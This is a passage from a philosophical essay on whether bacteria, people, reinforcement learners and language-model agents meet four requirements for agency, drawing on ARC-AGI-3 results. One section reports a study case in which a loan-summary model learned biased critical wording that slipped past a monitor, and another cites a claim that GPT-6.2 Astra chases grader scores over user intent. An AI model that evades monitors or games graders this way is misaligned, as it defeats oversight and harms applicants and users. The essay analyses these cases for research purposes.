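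The case for a represented goal is weaker. The protein that reverses the motors can affect the cell's position only by changing how often the cell tumbles, so by Ward's criterion it is probably a trigger. When the cell meets an attractive chemical and a harmful one together, both affect this protein, and the stronger signal prevails. This way of settling conflicts resembles the mechanisms for coherence that Shea describes, but if the cell represents no goals, it is not ranking them.

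The bacterium fails the requirement to represent the consequences of its actions, because nothing in it predicts what a run or a tumble would lead to. Some of its responses do anticipate events. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported that warming *E. coli* makes it turn down genes for living with oxygen, apparently because its ancestors usually ran short of oxygen soon after entering a warm gut. At most this is passive prediction, since it doesn't take the cell's own behaviour into account.

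### Accounts on which simple systems act

According to the John Templeton Foundation (2023), most biologists see no need to attribute agency to bacteria and regard them as sophisticated machines. The foundation asks why we should accept purposes in our own behaviour but rule them out in simpler organisms. Several philosophers have proposed conditions for agency that do not mention representation.

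Barandiaran and colleagues base agency on self-maintenance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that even very simple organisms have the goal of continuing to exist, and pursue it by regulating their exchanges with their surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards sugar gets the energy it needs to rebuild itself, including its flagella. A thermostat does nothing comparable, since heating the room does not maintain the thermostat. This is a principled way to separate the two, but some behaviour doesn't fit. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. One could say that these animals act for the sake of their colony or offspring, but then their goal is not their own continued existence.

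Other accounts appeal to affordances, the opportunities for action that a creature's surroundings offer. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that if agency presupposed cognition, we would have to regard bacteria as either automata or thinkers. He thinks they are too adaptive to be automata but lack thinkers' open-ended responsiveness to reasons, so he concludes that they are agents without cognition. Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, adds an account of when agents need cognition. On this account, simple agents respond directly to affordances, but more complex agents are often uncertain about what their surroundings offer, so they sometimes have to take the world to be a certain way, whether or not it is.

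If Djedovic is right, only sophisticated agents represent their environment. But he defines a goal as a state that an agent reaches reliably and by varied means, which does not exclude machines as simple as bacteria. A temperature controller that can open windows or turn on a heater also has goals in this sense, and it responds to what its surroundings allow.

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) holds that an organism can act without perceiving or representing anything, as long as the behaviour belongs to the whole organism and not just to a part. A single-celled creature's swimming can therefore be an action, but an animal's heartbeat is not an action of the animal. Such actions can succeed or fail by standards that the creature cannot recognise. It is hard to say, however, when behaviour belongs to the whole organism. Shivering involves most of a person's muscles and benefits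 the whole body, but it does not seem to be something the person does.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agency requires control acquired by learning. His example is a computer program that has to block an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program doesn't know at first what the arrows mean. The program is a network of links between inputs and outputs, and successful moves strengthen the links that produced them. As it learns, control passes to it from its designers. Räz regards the program as a rudimentary agent, although it contains no representation of reasons or intentions.

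The bacterium's few seconds of memory do not meet this condition. Räz thinks learning requires present behaviour to depend on past experience, but that this dependence is not enough for control. He also accepts that people are not agents at birth, which is a difficulty for his view if a newborn turning towards the breast is acting.

So critics of the four requirements disagree about which simple systems are agents. If agency depends on self-maintenance, the bacterium is an agent and Räz's program is not, and the reverse is true if it depends on learning.

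### The Kantian view of organisms

Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask two questions about biologists' talk of goals. One is whether it refers to something in the world. The other is whether biologists could explain the same behaviour without it. They compare three views:

| View | Is agency a real feature of organisms? | Could biology do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neo-Fisherian, after the geneticist Ronald Fisher | No | Yes, because talk of goals is shorthand, mainly for natural selection |
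| Neo-Aristotelian | Yes | No |
| Kantian | No, at least not in the way that mass is | No, because rational beings cannot understand organisms otherwise |

They favour the Kantian view, based on his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant imagines finding a regular hexagon drawn in the sand. The laws of nature do not favour this figure over countless others, so we assume that somebody drew it with a hexagon in mind. Similarly, the laws of mechanics do not favour the arrangement of hollow bones, wings and tail that allows a bird to fly. To make sense of the arrangement, we have to think of the parts in relation to the whole bird and what it does. But unlike the parts of a watch, a bird's parts produce and maintain one another, so we need not suppose that a craftsman made the bird. For Kant, purpose is a principle that guides our study of organisms rather than a fact we discover about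 them.

Desmond and Huneman extend this reasoning from how organisms develop to how they behave. They argue that any finite reasoner, even one with the computing power of the largest supercomputer, would have to see organisms as agents.

If they are right, the a priori element in agency concerns the observer, since rational beings have to apply the concept to bacteria, whatever bacteria contain. This does not support the four requirements. Desmond and Huneman define agency without mentioning representation. For them, an agent is a system that has a purpose, responds to changes in its environment so as to achieve that purpose as fully as possible, and is itself a cause of achieving it. They add the last condition to exclude things like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

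Natural selection is the main challenge to Desmond and Huneman's view. A biologist can explain why a rise in sugar makes a bacterium tumble less by describing its receptors and motors, and can explain why it has this machinery by pointing out that ancestors with it found more food and left more descendants. The biologist doesn't need to mention the bacterium's purposes in either explanation. Desmond and Huneman accept that this may be adequate for bacteria climbing gradients. They doubt that it works for organisms that behave adaptively in surroundings their ancestors never met, since machinery shaped by one environment would produce the right behaviour in a very different one only by luck. A defender of natural selection can reply that the two environments probably share the cues that mattered. Desmond and Huneman leave this dispute open, and conclude only that nobody should assume science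 can dispense with agency.

Biologists may have to think about what an organism needs in order to decide which mechanisms to look for. That is much weaker than the claim that no finite reasoner could ever do without thinking about purposes. Kant's hexagon example does not support the stronger claim. Snow crystals are often regular hexagons because of how water molecules bond, and nobody has to have a hexagon in mind. We cannot tell by reflection which patterns natural processes favour, and Darwin discovered a process that favours arrangements that let birds fly.

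### Whistling and acts of anger

The people in the human examples have all four capacities, so these examples cannot refute the thesis in the same way. An agent need not use every capacity on every occasion, as with the driver who goes to the office by mistake. But the examples are a problem for arguments such as Mises's and Smith's, which derive the structure of agency from the claim that every action has a goal.

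O'Brien notes that someone who whistles a tune while working seems to act purposefully without having a purpose in mind. She suggests that purposeful behaviour typically follows a course that events can disrupt. A whistler who hits a wrong note may go back and correct it, which suggests that some internal state specifies how the tune should go. If so, the whistler represents a goal without thinking about it. It is harder to find a goal in idle finger-drumming, because there is no tune for the drummer to get wrong.

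According to *Explaining emotional outbursts*, Hursthouse sets three conditions for arational actions, such as tearing one's clothes in grief: the person acts intentionally, does not act for a reason, and would not have acted without being in the grip of an emotion. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* points out that if she is right, some emotional actions are counterexamples to the view that a belief and a desire cause and explain every intentional action. Smith replies that someone who tears up a photograph wants to do just that, but this leaves out what is distinctive about an outburst, because an actor in a play could have the same desire without any anger.

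The four requirements depend more on whether an angry person represents an outcome than on whether they have a reason to act. Someone who gouges out the eyes in a rival's picture aims for the eyes rather than the frame, and can tell when the eyes are gone. This is good evidence that they represent a goal, even if they see no reason to pursue it. Jumping for joy is a better counterexample, because it has no obvious outcome beyond the jump.

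### Practices instead of goals

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay on ethics and AI, argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. Instead, people act rationally by aligning their actions with practices such as mathematics, friendship and craft. A practice includes actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. Actions that do well by its standards tend to lead to more such actions.

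The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks that the best mathematics is part of a larger story and gives rise to further good mathematics of many kinds. The essay reasons roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians do not value their work only as an exercise of reason. That would make it a ritual, whereas they want to advance mathematics.
2. They do not value it only as a means to something else either. If working on mathematics is not what is good about mathematics, it is hard to say what is.
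3. They therefore aim at excellent mathematics, which is valuable in itself and also helps to bring about more of it.

The essay sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness, for example, promotes it by being kind. This rules out some effective means. A scientist who cared only about spreading the truth might use bribery or fraud when it worked, but one committed to science tries to spread the truth by doing good research.

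The essay's examples contain goals in the ordinary sense. Its gymnasts practise flips to get better at them, and its novelists revise chapters to improve their manuscripts. A better manuscript is a state of affairs towards which a novelist directs their behaviour, which is all that the four requirements mean by a goal. The essay's objection applies only to agents that evaluate outcomes separately from the actions that produce them, and that usually choose actions by the value of their outcomes.

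The essay also proposes a rule for choosing actions, which adds two scores. For someone committed to kindness, one score measures how kind an action is, and the other measures how kind the person's future actions would be as a result. Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit on the future score is lower, so the rule allows a small sacrifice of present kindness for the sake of the future but not a large one. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3, and someone has a sick friend and a chance to train as a hospital volunteer. A long visit to the friend scores 9 now and 1 for the future. A shorter visit followed by the training scores 8 and 3, and abandoning the friend for the training scores 2 and 3. The totals are 10, 11 and 5, so the person makes the shorter visit and then does the training.

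To follow this rule, an agent has to represent future kindness as a goal, have information about its surroundings, predict what each option would lead to, and rank the options, so the rule involves all four requirements. According to a footnote, deliberation of this kind may still count as maximising expected utility, with an unnatural-looking utility function. This alone proves little, since any behaviour fits some utility function. The rule is better evidence of the structure because it describes how the agent deliberates.

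Another footnote describes a case in which a billionaire will give $100 billion to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The division would not be excellent mathematics, but doing it would be the best thing Lurie could do for mathematics. The essay treats this as an exception to the usual match between excellent work and work that promotes more of it. It seems clearly rational for Lurie to accept, and only the outcome explains why. Practices also depend on ordinary goals. The essay discusses whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office, and suggests that practices rely on supporting activities. She takes the bus to reach her office, whether or not the ride counts as mathematics.

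The essay is right that people care about how they achieve things. A good scientist would prefer a career that established truths honestly to one that established the same truths by fraud. An agent's ranking may therefore have to cover ways of acting as well as results, but the agent still needs a ranking.

### Three responses and what they cost

Someone who accepts the four requirements can respond to an apparent counterexample by denying that it is agency, by finding the structure in it after all, or by weakening the requirements. Each response has a cost:

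| Case | Deny that it is agency | Find the structure in it | Weaken the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium climbing a gradient | We need another way to distinguish swimming from drifting in a current. | Representation becomes so undemanding that a thermostat may have it too. | We need some other condition to exclude thermostats. |
| Whistling at work | Whistling becomes like hiccuping, although the whistler can stop at will. | We need evidence of a state that specifies the tune. | If only the capacity to represent goals matters, we can no longer infer the structure from a single action. |
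| Attacking a photograph in anger | People no longer act when they lash out, though we hold them responsible for it. | If the action can be its own goal, having a goal means very little. | Some intentional actions need no goal, so Smith's argument fails. |
| Doing mathematics | Some of the most thoughtful things people do are not actions. | We have to count ways of acting among the things an agent ranks. | We lose the usual explanation of why mathematicians choose one problem over another. |

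For mathematics, the best response is clearly to show that the structure is present after all. For whistling and anger, it is reasonable to require only that the agent has the relevant capacities, not that it uses them every time. Neither response helps with the bacterium, which cannot predict the results of its actions, so we must either deny that bacteria are agents or give up at least one requirement. Even an animal that seems to want something may lack the structure. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do.

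Pacherie offers a way to make this choice less stark. She asks what minimal conditions behaviour simpler than intentional action must meet to be genuine agency, then turns to conscious agency and to joint agency, where practices such as mathematics would naturally fit. Samir Okasha also arranges concepts of agency from minimal to maximal. According to Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, Okasha's minimal concept covers any source of action whose motive force is internal. That might include a clockwork toy, so the lower end of such an ordering needs conditions like the ones Pacherie looks for.

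O'Brien gives three examples. She imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly towards nectar despite abundant evidence of a barrier, because sensing nectar triggers its flight directly. A cat stalks a pigeon, notices a dog, and retreats to wait until the dog has moved away. It has desires and adjusts to new information, but it doesn't recognise that it has more than one option. A child reaches for an apple, sees that her friend objects, thinks about what to do, and decides to leave it. O'Brien doubts that the bee is an intentional agent, but she gives reasons for a general category that includes both the cat and the child. The cat seems to represent a goal and its surroundings, but only the child chooses between options she recognises as options. If O'Brien's description of the cat is right, animals can act intentionally without comparing the consequences of their options.

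## Which artificial systems meet the requirements

Older artificial systems, such as thermostats and chess programs, are fairly easy to check against the four requirements because engineers know how they built them. Biologists, by contrast, have to infer what goes on inside a cat from its behaviour and nervous system. Language models are harder to check than older artificial systems because training shapes their inner workings and nobody designs them in detail.

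### Russell and Norvig's ladder

Russell and Norvig arrange agents in order of sophistication. Tinelli (2018), in *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides that Russell originally developed, describes a driverless taxi at each level:

1. A simple reflex taxi follows rules about what it senses now. If the car in front is braking, it brakes.
2. A model-based reflex taxi also keeps a record. It remembers that the car in front signalled left, and whether it has a passenger.
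3. A goal-based taxi has a destination and works out which turnings would take it there.
4. A utility-based taxi can also compare different ways of getting there, for example by trading a shorter journey against lower fuel consumption.

| Taxi | Represents goals | Ranks them | Represents its environment | Represents consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | No | No | Only what it senses now | No |
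| Model-based reflex | No | No | Yes | Only to update its record |
| Goal-based | Yes | Only as success or failure | Yes | Yes |
| Utility-based | Yes | Yes, with a utility function | Yes | Yes |

The model-based reflex taxi is a borderline case for the requirement to represent consequences. When it turns left, it has to update its record to show that whatever was on its right is now behind it, so it has some information about what its actions do. But it uses this information only to keep track of where things are, and its rules still determine what it does next. If an agent has to use predicted consequences to choose between options, this taxi is not an agent.

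Under the thesis, the goal-based taxi is therefore an agent, but the model-based reflex taxi isn't. A goal-based taxi with one destination has no competing goals, so it doesn't need a finer ranking. Russell and Norvig call all four taxis agents, and Tinelli's slides list thermostats as agents too. But all three writers are classifying designs for engineers, and don't argue that a thermostat has anything important in common with a person.

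Engineers can add learning to any of the four designs, so it is not a level on the ladder. This conflicts with Butlin's view that a system gets goals only by learning from the effects of its outputs. A utility-based taxi with every value and prediction supplied by engineers would meet the four requirements, but by Butlin's standard it would have no goals. A reflex taxi that had learned its rules from the results of thousands of journeys could have goals by his standard, even though it would fail the four requirements.

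### Reinforcement learners

A reinforcement learner is a system that learns from rewards which actions to take. Suppose a game offers a choice between a coin worth 1 point and a key worth 0 points that opens a chest worth 10. With enough practice, the system takes the key because it is trained to maximize total reward, whereas one that learned only from immediate rewards would take the coin.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that some of them can do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The argument for minimal agency uses Butlin's condition for having goals, which reinforcement learners meet because their training takes account of how their outputs affect later situations. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, summarises the argument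 that some systems act for reasons. Model-based learners represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and use this to choose what to do. They therefore act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, such as the fact that the key opens the chest.

The four requirements separate model-free from model-based learners more sharply than Butlin does. A model-free learner that takes the key because of a stored value compares actions but doesn't represent their consequences, so it fails the fourth requirement even though Butlin counts it as a minimal agent. A model-based learner represents an outcome, values it, keeps track of its situation and predicts the consequences of its actions, so it meets all four requirements.

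AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, is a real system that meets the four requirements within the game, though the only environment it represents is a board. It ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and it uses the rules of the game to search ahead through possible moves. Chai and Railton describe how it developed a complex way of evaluating positions by playing against itself, and report that its play improved as its developers removed human input.

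Dung objects that what Butlin calls acting for reasons is only goal-directed control. Philosophers often require more, because parts of the brain that control movement may also calculate the results of possible movements, and we don't usually regard those calculations as a person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, which AlphaZero can't do.

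This seems a fair objection to Butlin's use of the word "reasons", but it doesn't affect the four requirements, which don't include reflection. Dung makes the ability to reflect only part of a sufficient condition, and leaves open whether less sophisticated systems could act for reasons in some other way. That is sensible, since a cat that retreats from a dog has a reason to retreat even if it can't think about that reason.

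### A language model by itself

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. It adds one token to the text and repeats the process. For example, someone might describe a broken machine to a model that has no tools and ask what to do.

**Goals.** Dung suggests that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model, before further training, is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This instrumentalist use of "goal" doesn't show that the model represents anything. A realist could look for an internal state that steers the model towards an outcome by various means. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a small example while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", internal features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which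 it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

By Ward's criterion, the features appear to represent a goal, because they make the line end in a certain word and the model varies the wording before it to reach that word. The experiment also shows that a model trained to produce one token at a time can prepare for something several words ahead. But ending a line of verse with a certain word is a very modest goal, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model represents a repaired machine as a goal when it gives advice on repairing one.

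**Ranking.** The largest models' stated preferences rarely form cycles, though a model may have several orderings and use different ones in different conversations. This is enough to meet the weak requirement that an agent be able to compare some of its goals.

**Environment.** The model has a lot of general information about machines, but its only information about this machine is what the user typed. If the user is mistaken about which belt snapped, the model cannot check. It can still represent the machine, rightly or wrongly, until the conversation ends. Without some kind of memory, it starts the next conversation with no record of this one.

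**Consequences.** In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) distinguish between knowing which things tend to occur together (association), knowing what would happen if one acted (intervention), and being able to imagine what would have happened if one had acted differently (counterfactuals). They place language models at the level of association because the models have only correlations between prompts and responses. Chai and Railton, however, think the patterns in these models can support answers to "What if?" questions, though they regard the models' counterfactual reasoning as still relatively shallow.

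Miehling and colleagues seem to infer too much from how the models learn. Training material includes many reports of what happened when somebody pressed a button or replaced a belt, so a model could learn about the effects of actions by learning to predict text. But the ability to describe consequences when asked does not show that a model uses them to choose its own outputs. For example, it might correctly say that a vague answer would confuse the user and still give one.

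Butlin's account gives a different verdict, which depends on how the model was trained. In the first stage, a model predicts the next token of texts that people have already written, so its predictions don't affect the text it receives next. In this respect it resembles the image classifier AlexNet, which has a function but no goal. Developers now often follow this stage with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, where each output changes the situation the model faces next. Two models could therefore give the same advice about the machine even though only one has goals in Butlin's sense.

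### The same model with tools and memory

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent based on a language model as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that writes prompts, runs the tools the model asks for, and keeps track of the state of the task. It takes the model through a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, without a person having to guide each step.

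Suppose the harness gives the model access to the machine's sensors, the stock list and the engineer's calendar. The model can check which belt has snapped, try to order a new one, find out that the supplier has none, and book the engineer instead. This access greatly improves how the model represents its environment, because it can keep a lasting record and correct it by checking the environment. It also gives the model a use for its predictions, since the model has to decide which tool to use next and can compare the result with what it expected.

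The task description stays in the prompt or in the model's notes and leads to different actions as circumstances change, which makes it a good candidate for a represented goal. Systems vary in how well they keep track of such a goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model announcement from September 2026, reports that earlier models sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request. According to the company, Astra can take in new requirements and answer side questions without dropping the broader task. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they identify a specific failure. A system that loses track of its task after each message has a series of goals but no stable order of priority among them.

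Users of a later version complain of a different problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing whatever an automated grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. If this is right, the system has goals, but it is hard to say which ones.

One can also ask which parts of a system count as the agent. If the task description is in a file and the predictions come from a program that the model wrote, the model meets some of the requirements only with the help of that file and program. The obvious answer is to count the model and its harness together as the agent, although Abel and colleagues argue that where to draw this boundary is one of the choices that make agency depend on a frame.

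### When several goals fit the same behaviour

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is hard to tell what a language model believes and wants. Their examples concern deception but bear on goals in general. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. Only their poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, acts on a prediction of what her behaviour will bring about.

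In one of their cases, researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training data favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which led to the biased decision without alerting the monitor. At least two explanations fit:

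- The model predicts that critical language will influence the decision and escape the monitor, and chooses it for that reason.
- Training has produced a habit of describing some nationalities more critically, and the model predicts nothing about the decision or the monitor.

Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the task was so narrow, but say further investigation is needed to find out. If it is a habit, the model has only learned a response and, unlike on the other explanation, does not represent the consequences of its actions.

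A third possibility is that the model is role-playing. Researchers often elicit deception by placing a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it. A model that says something false in such a scenario may be trying to mislead someone, or may only be continuing the story as instructed. Smith and colleagues also point out that a prompt can change what a model believes. A statement that contradicts what the model said elsewhere may therefore be honest.

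They recommend changing the circumstances and observing what the model does. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. One could test the loan model by telling it that the second reader will ignore the tone of the summary. If it still uses critical language, this suggests a habit. The test resembles the devaluation experiments with rats, except that the experimenter removes the link between the action and the result instead of the value of the result.

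Such tests can rule out some explanations, but they have a weakness with language models, because the new instruction might lead the model to play a different part, or the model might not believe it. Smith and colleagues conclude that ascribing beliefs and goals to current models is difficult, and that there may be no determinate answer. An instrumentalist could accept that there is none, and say that a model has a goal only to the extent that ascribing that goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. A realist would have to look inside the model, as the researchers did with the rhymes.

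### ARC-AGI-3

It is easier to find out whether a system can work out what its situation requires. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a set of 135 small computer games made for this purpose, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action per turn, such as pressing one of five keys or selecting a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each combines several rules that the player has to discover. The test is meant to measure four abilities:

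- exploring an unfamiliar environment;
- building a model that predicts what will happen;
- identifying which future states to aim for;
- planning a way to reach them.

These correspond closely to the requirements about goals, environment and consequences.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 has an efficiency of 10/20, and its score for the level is the square of this, or 25%. A system that needs 100 actions gets 1%. A system that tries actions at random therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually completes the level. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

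The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

#### Is the player told its goal?

The foundation's prompt for language models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," although the foundation says that players are "never told the objective nor provided instructions". OpenAI says the models can see which level they are on, but not how the test scores them. The models therefore have a goal from the start and can tell when they have made progress. They still have to find out what counts as winning, for example that a level ends when a certain shape reaches a certain place.

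This is harder than following explicit instructions, but it is not the same as choosing one's own goals. The foundation says goal-setting depends partly on the player's "own intrinsic drive", which the test does not measure. The human testers also knew they were there to play games and received $5 for each one they solved.

#### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports on 160 recorded games and calls one common type of failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", meaning that a model was right about what an action did on the screen but wrong about how the game worked.

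By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on an adapted one, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that it was the first model to reach 100%.

The two set-ups differ in what the model can keep between turns. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize, the adapted one uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve its hidden reasoning and compress long conversations. Neither set-up gives the model hints about the games.

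Memory made a larger difference than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% on the standard set-up at the maximum setting. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. So whether a system has an adequate record of its environment may depend on the harness as much as on the model.

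A harness can also contribute too much, so that part of the understanding of a game belongs to the people who wrote the harness. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but in another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that researchers had built strategies into the harness that worked for some games but not for others.

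#### What success shows

Astra's notes are direct evidence of how it played. One records the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Others match controls to their effects or list several changes to make in order. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards. The first found routes, and later ones handled combat and predicted how patrols would move. Astra used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

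This is strong evidence that Astra represents its environment and the consequences of its actions. A habit or lookup table would explain the results poorly, because the games were new and Astra usually needed few attempts. On the adapted set-up at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the system explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He adds that outsiders don't know how robust this ability is, and that little is known about how the system works.

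Success is also good evidence that Astra represents goals in a modest sense. To plan a sequence of moves, it has to identify a state that would complete the level and keep pursuing it as things change. However, a system can make some progress without doing this. The system that won a trial competition in August 2025 completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% by learning to predict which actions would change the picture and using those predictions to explore. It had no comparable model of what it was trying to achieve.

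The test provides little evidence about ranking. The player's overall goal is to win, and no other goal competes with that. It may have to choose between two plans, but it can do this by estimating which is more likely to work. A test of ranking would need games in which a player could, for example, finish sooner by giving up something else it had reason to want.

ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules, definite endings and no random events. A maintenance robot has to deal with parts that sometimes fail and colleagues who change their minds. Success in the games therefore shows that Astra can build and use a world model, but not how well it would do so in a workshop.

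### How the verdict changes with the criterion

Even if we agreed about everything GPT-6 Astra can do, we could disagree about whether it is an agent, because researchers propose different criteria.

Dung describes agency along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which is minimal if ascribing goals helps to predict the system, and high if it compares the expected value of its options;
- autonomy, or being active without someone's prompting and relying on what one has learned;
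- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, which requires having learned that some things are useful as means;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

Dung doesn't combine these into a single score. A bacterium moves by itself and affects the physical world but can't plan, while a game-playing reinforcement learner can plan but affects only a virtual world. It would be arbitrary to say which is more of an agent.

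Miehling and colleagues say a system has functional agency if it can generate actions that serve an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat fails the last condition, but a robotic gripper meets it if it adjusts its grasp after one of its fingers becomes less responsive. They treat systems that meet all three conditions as having different degrees of agency.

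*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) argues for a stricter definition of "agent" in AI research. Under this definition, an agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue adaptable goals through multi-step plans, and keep a record of its environment between interactions. Basic chatbots and models without memory don't qualify. Systems that qualify can differ in how "agentic" they are.

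In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that free will requires intentional agency, alternative courses of action, and beliefs and desires that make a difference to what one does. Intentional agency is therefore only one of three conditions. In the spirit of Dennett, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as meeting these conditions, not whether its program is unpredictable. List does not claim that any current system has free will.

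Chai and Railton's seven capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Assessing a system against them gives a profile of its capacities rather than a yes-or-no answer about whether it is an agent. Chai and Railton note that image classifiers don't usually count as agents, because they take no actions beyond predicting and categorising.

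The table applies these criteria to GPT-6 Astra when it answers a single typed question without tools and when it plays an ARC-AGI-3 game and keeps notes.

| Criterion | Answering one question | Playing a game with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives its environment and acts on it | Agent | Agent |
| Has learned from the later effects of its outputs | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |
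| Functional agency | Low degree at most | Higher degree, since its notes record what its actions do |
| Minimum requirements for the word "agent" | Not an agent | Agent, if changes in a game count as lasting effects |
| Intentional agency, as a condition of free will | Agent if beliefs and desires best explain the answer | Probably an agent |
| Five dimensions | No efficacy and little autonomy | Clear planning, low efficacy |
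| Seven capacities | Low profile | Much higher profile |
| The four requirements | Unclear, mainly because it may not use predictions to choose | Good evidence for all except ranking |

The model is the same in both columns, but it does better on most of the criteria when it plays a game and keeps notes. The exceptions are the broadest criterion, which only requires a system to perceive its environment and act on it, and the criterion based on training.

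Some of these disagreements are only about words. Bent avoids the term "agency" because of its philosophical associations. He proposes the minimum requirements so that researchers can compare systems and policymakers know what a rule covers. A philosopher who thinks a chatbot can be an agent doesn't have to object to these requirements.

Both Bent and Dung give weight to a system's direct effects on the world, and Dung says that language models without additions lack efficacy because they only produce text. But Dung also accepts that people with locked-in syndrome are agents, even though they can communicate only by moving their eyes and depend on others to act on what they communicate. So any good reason to deny that a chatbot is an agent has to come from what happens inside it, not from the fact that it only produces text.

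The same is true of minimal autonomy. Dung notes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, whereas animals act unprompted. A programmer could remove this difference with a timer that prompted the model every hour to look for something to do. The timer would not give the model new goals or a better picture of the world, so it is hard to believe that it could turn a non-agent into an agent.

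The source of a system's goals is harder to dismiss. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most AI systems' final goals, as a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and leave the system to form sub-goals and plans. Miehling and colleagues' definition likewise concerns freedom in choosing means, not ends. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra works out what counts as winning, but its goal of winning comes from the prompt. Chai and Railton don't think this rules out agency, but they point out that people and other animals also revise their final goals, which helps them adapt when circumstances change.
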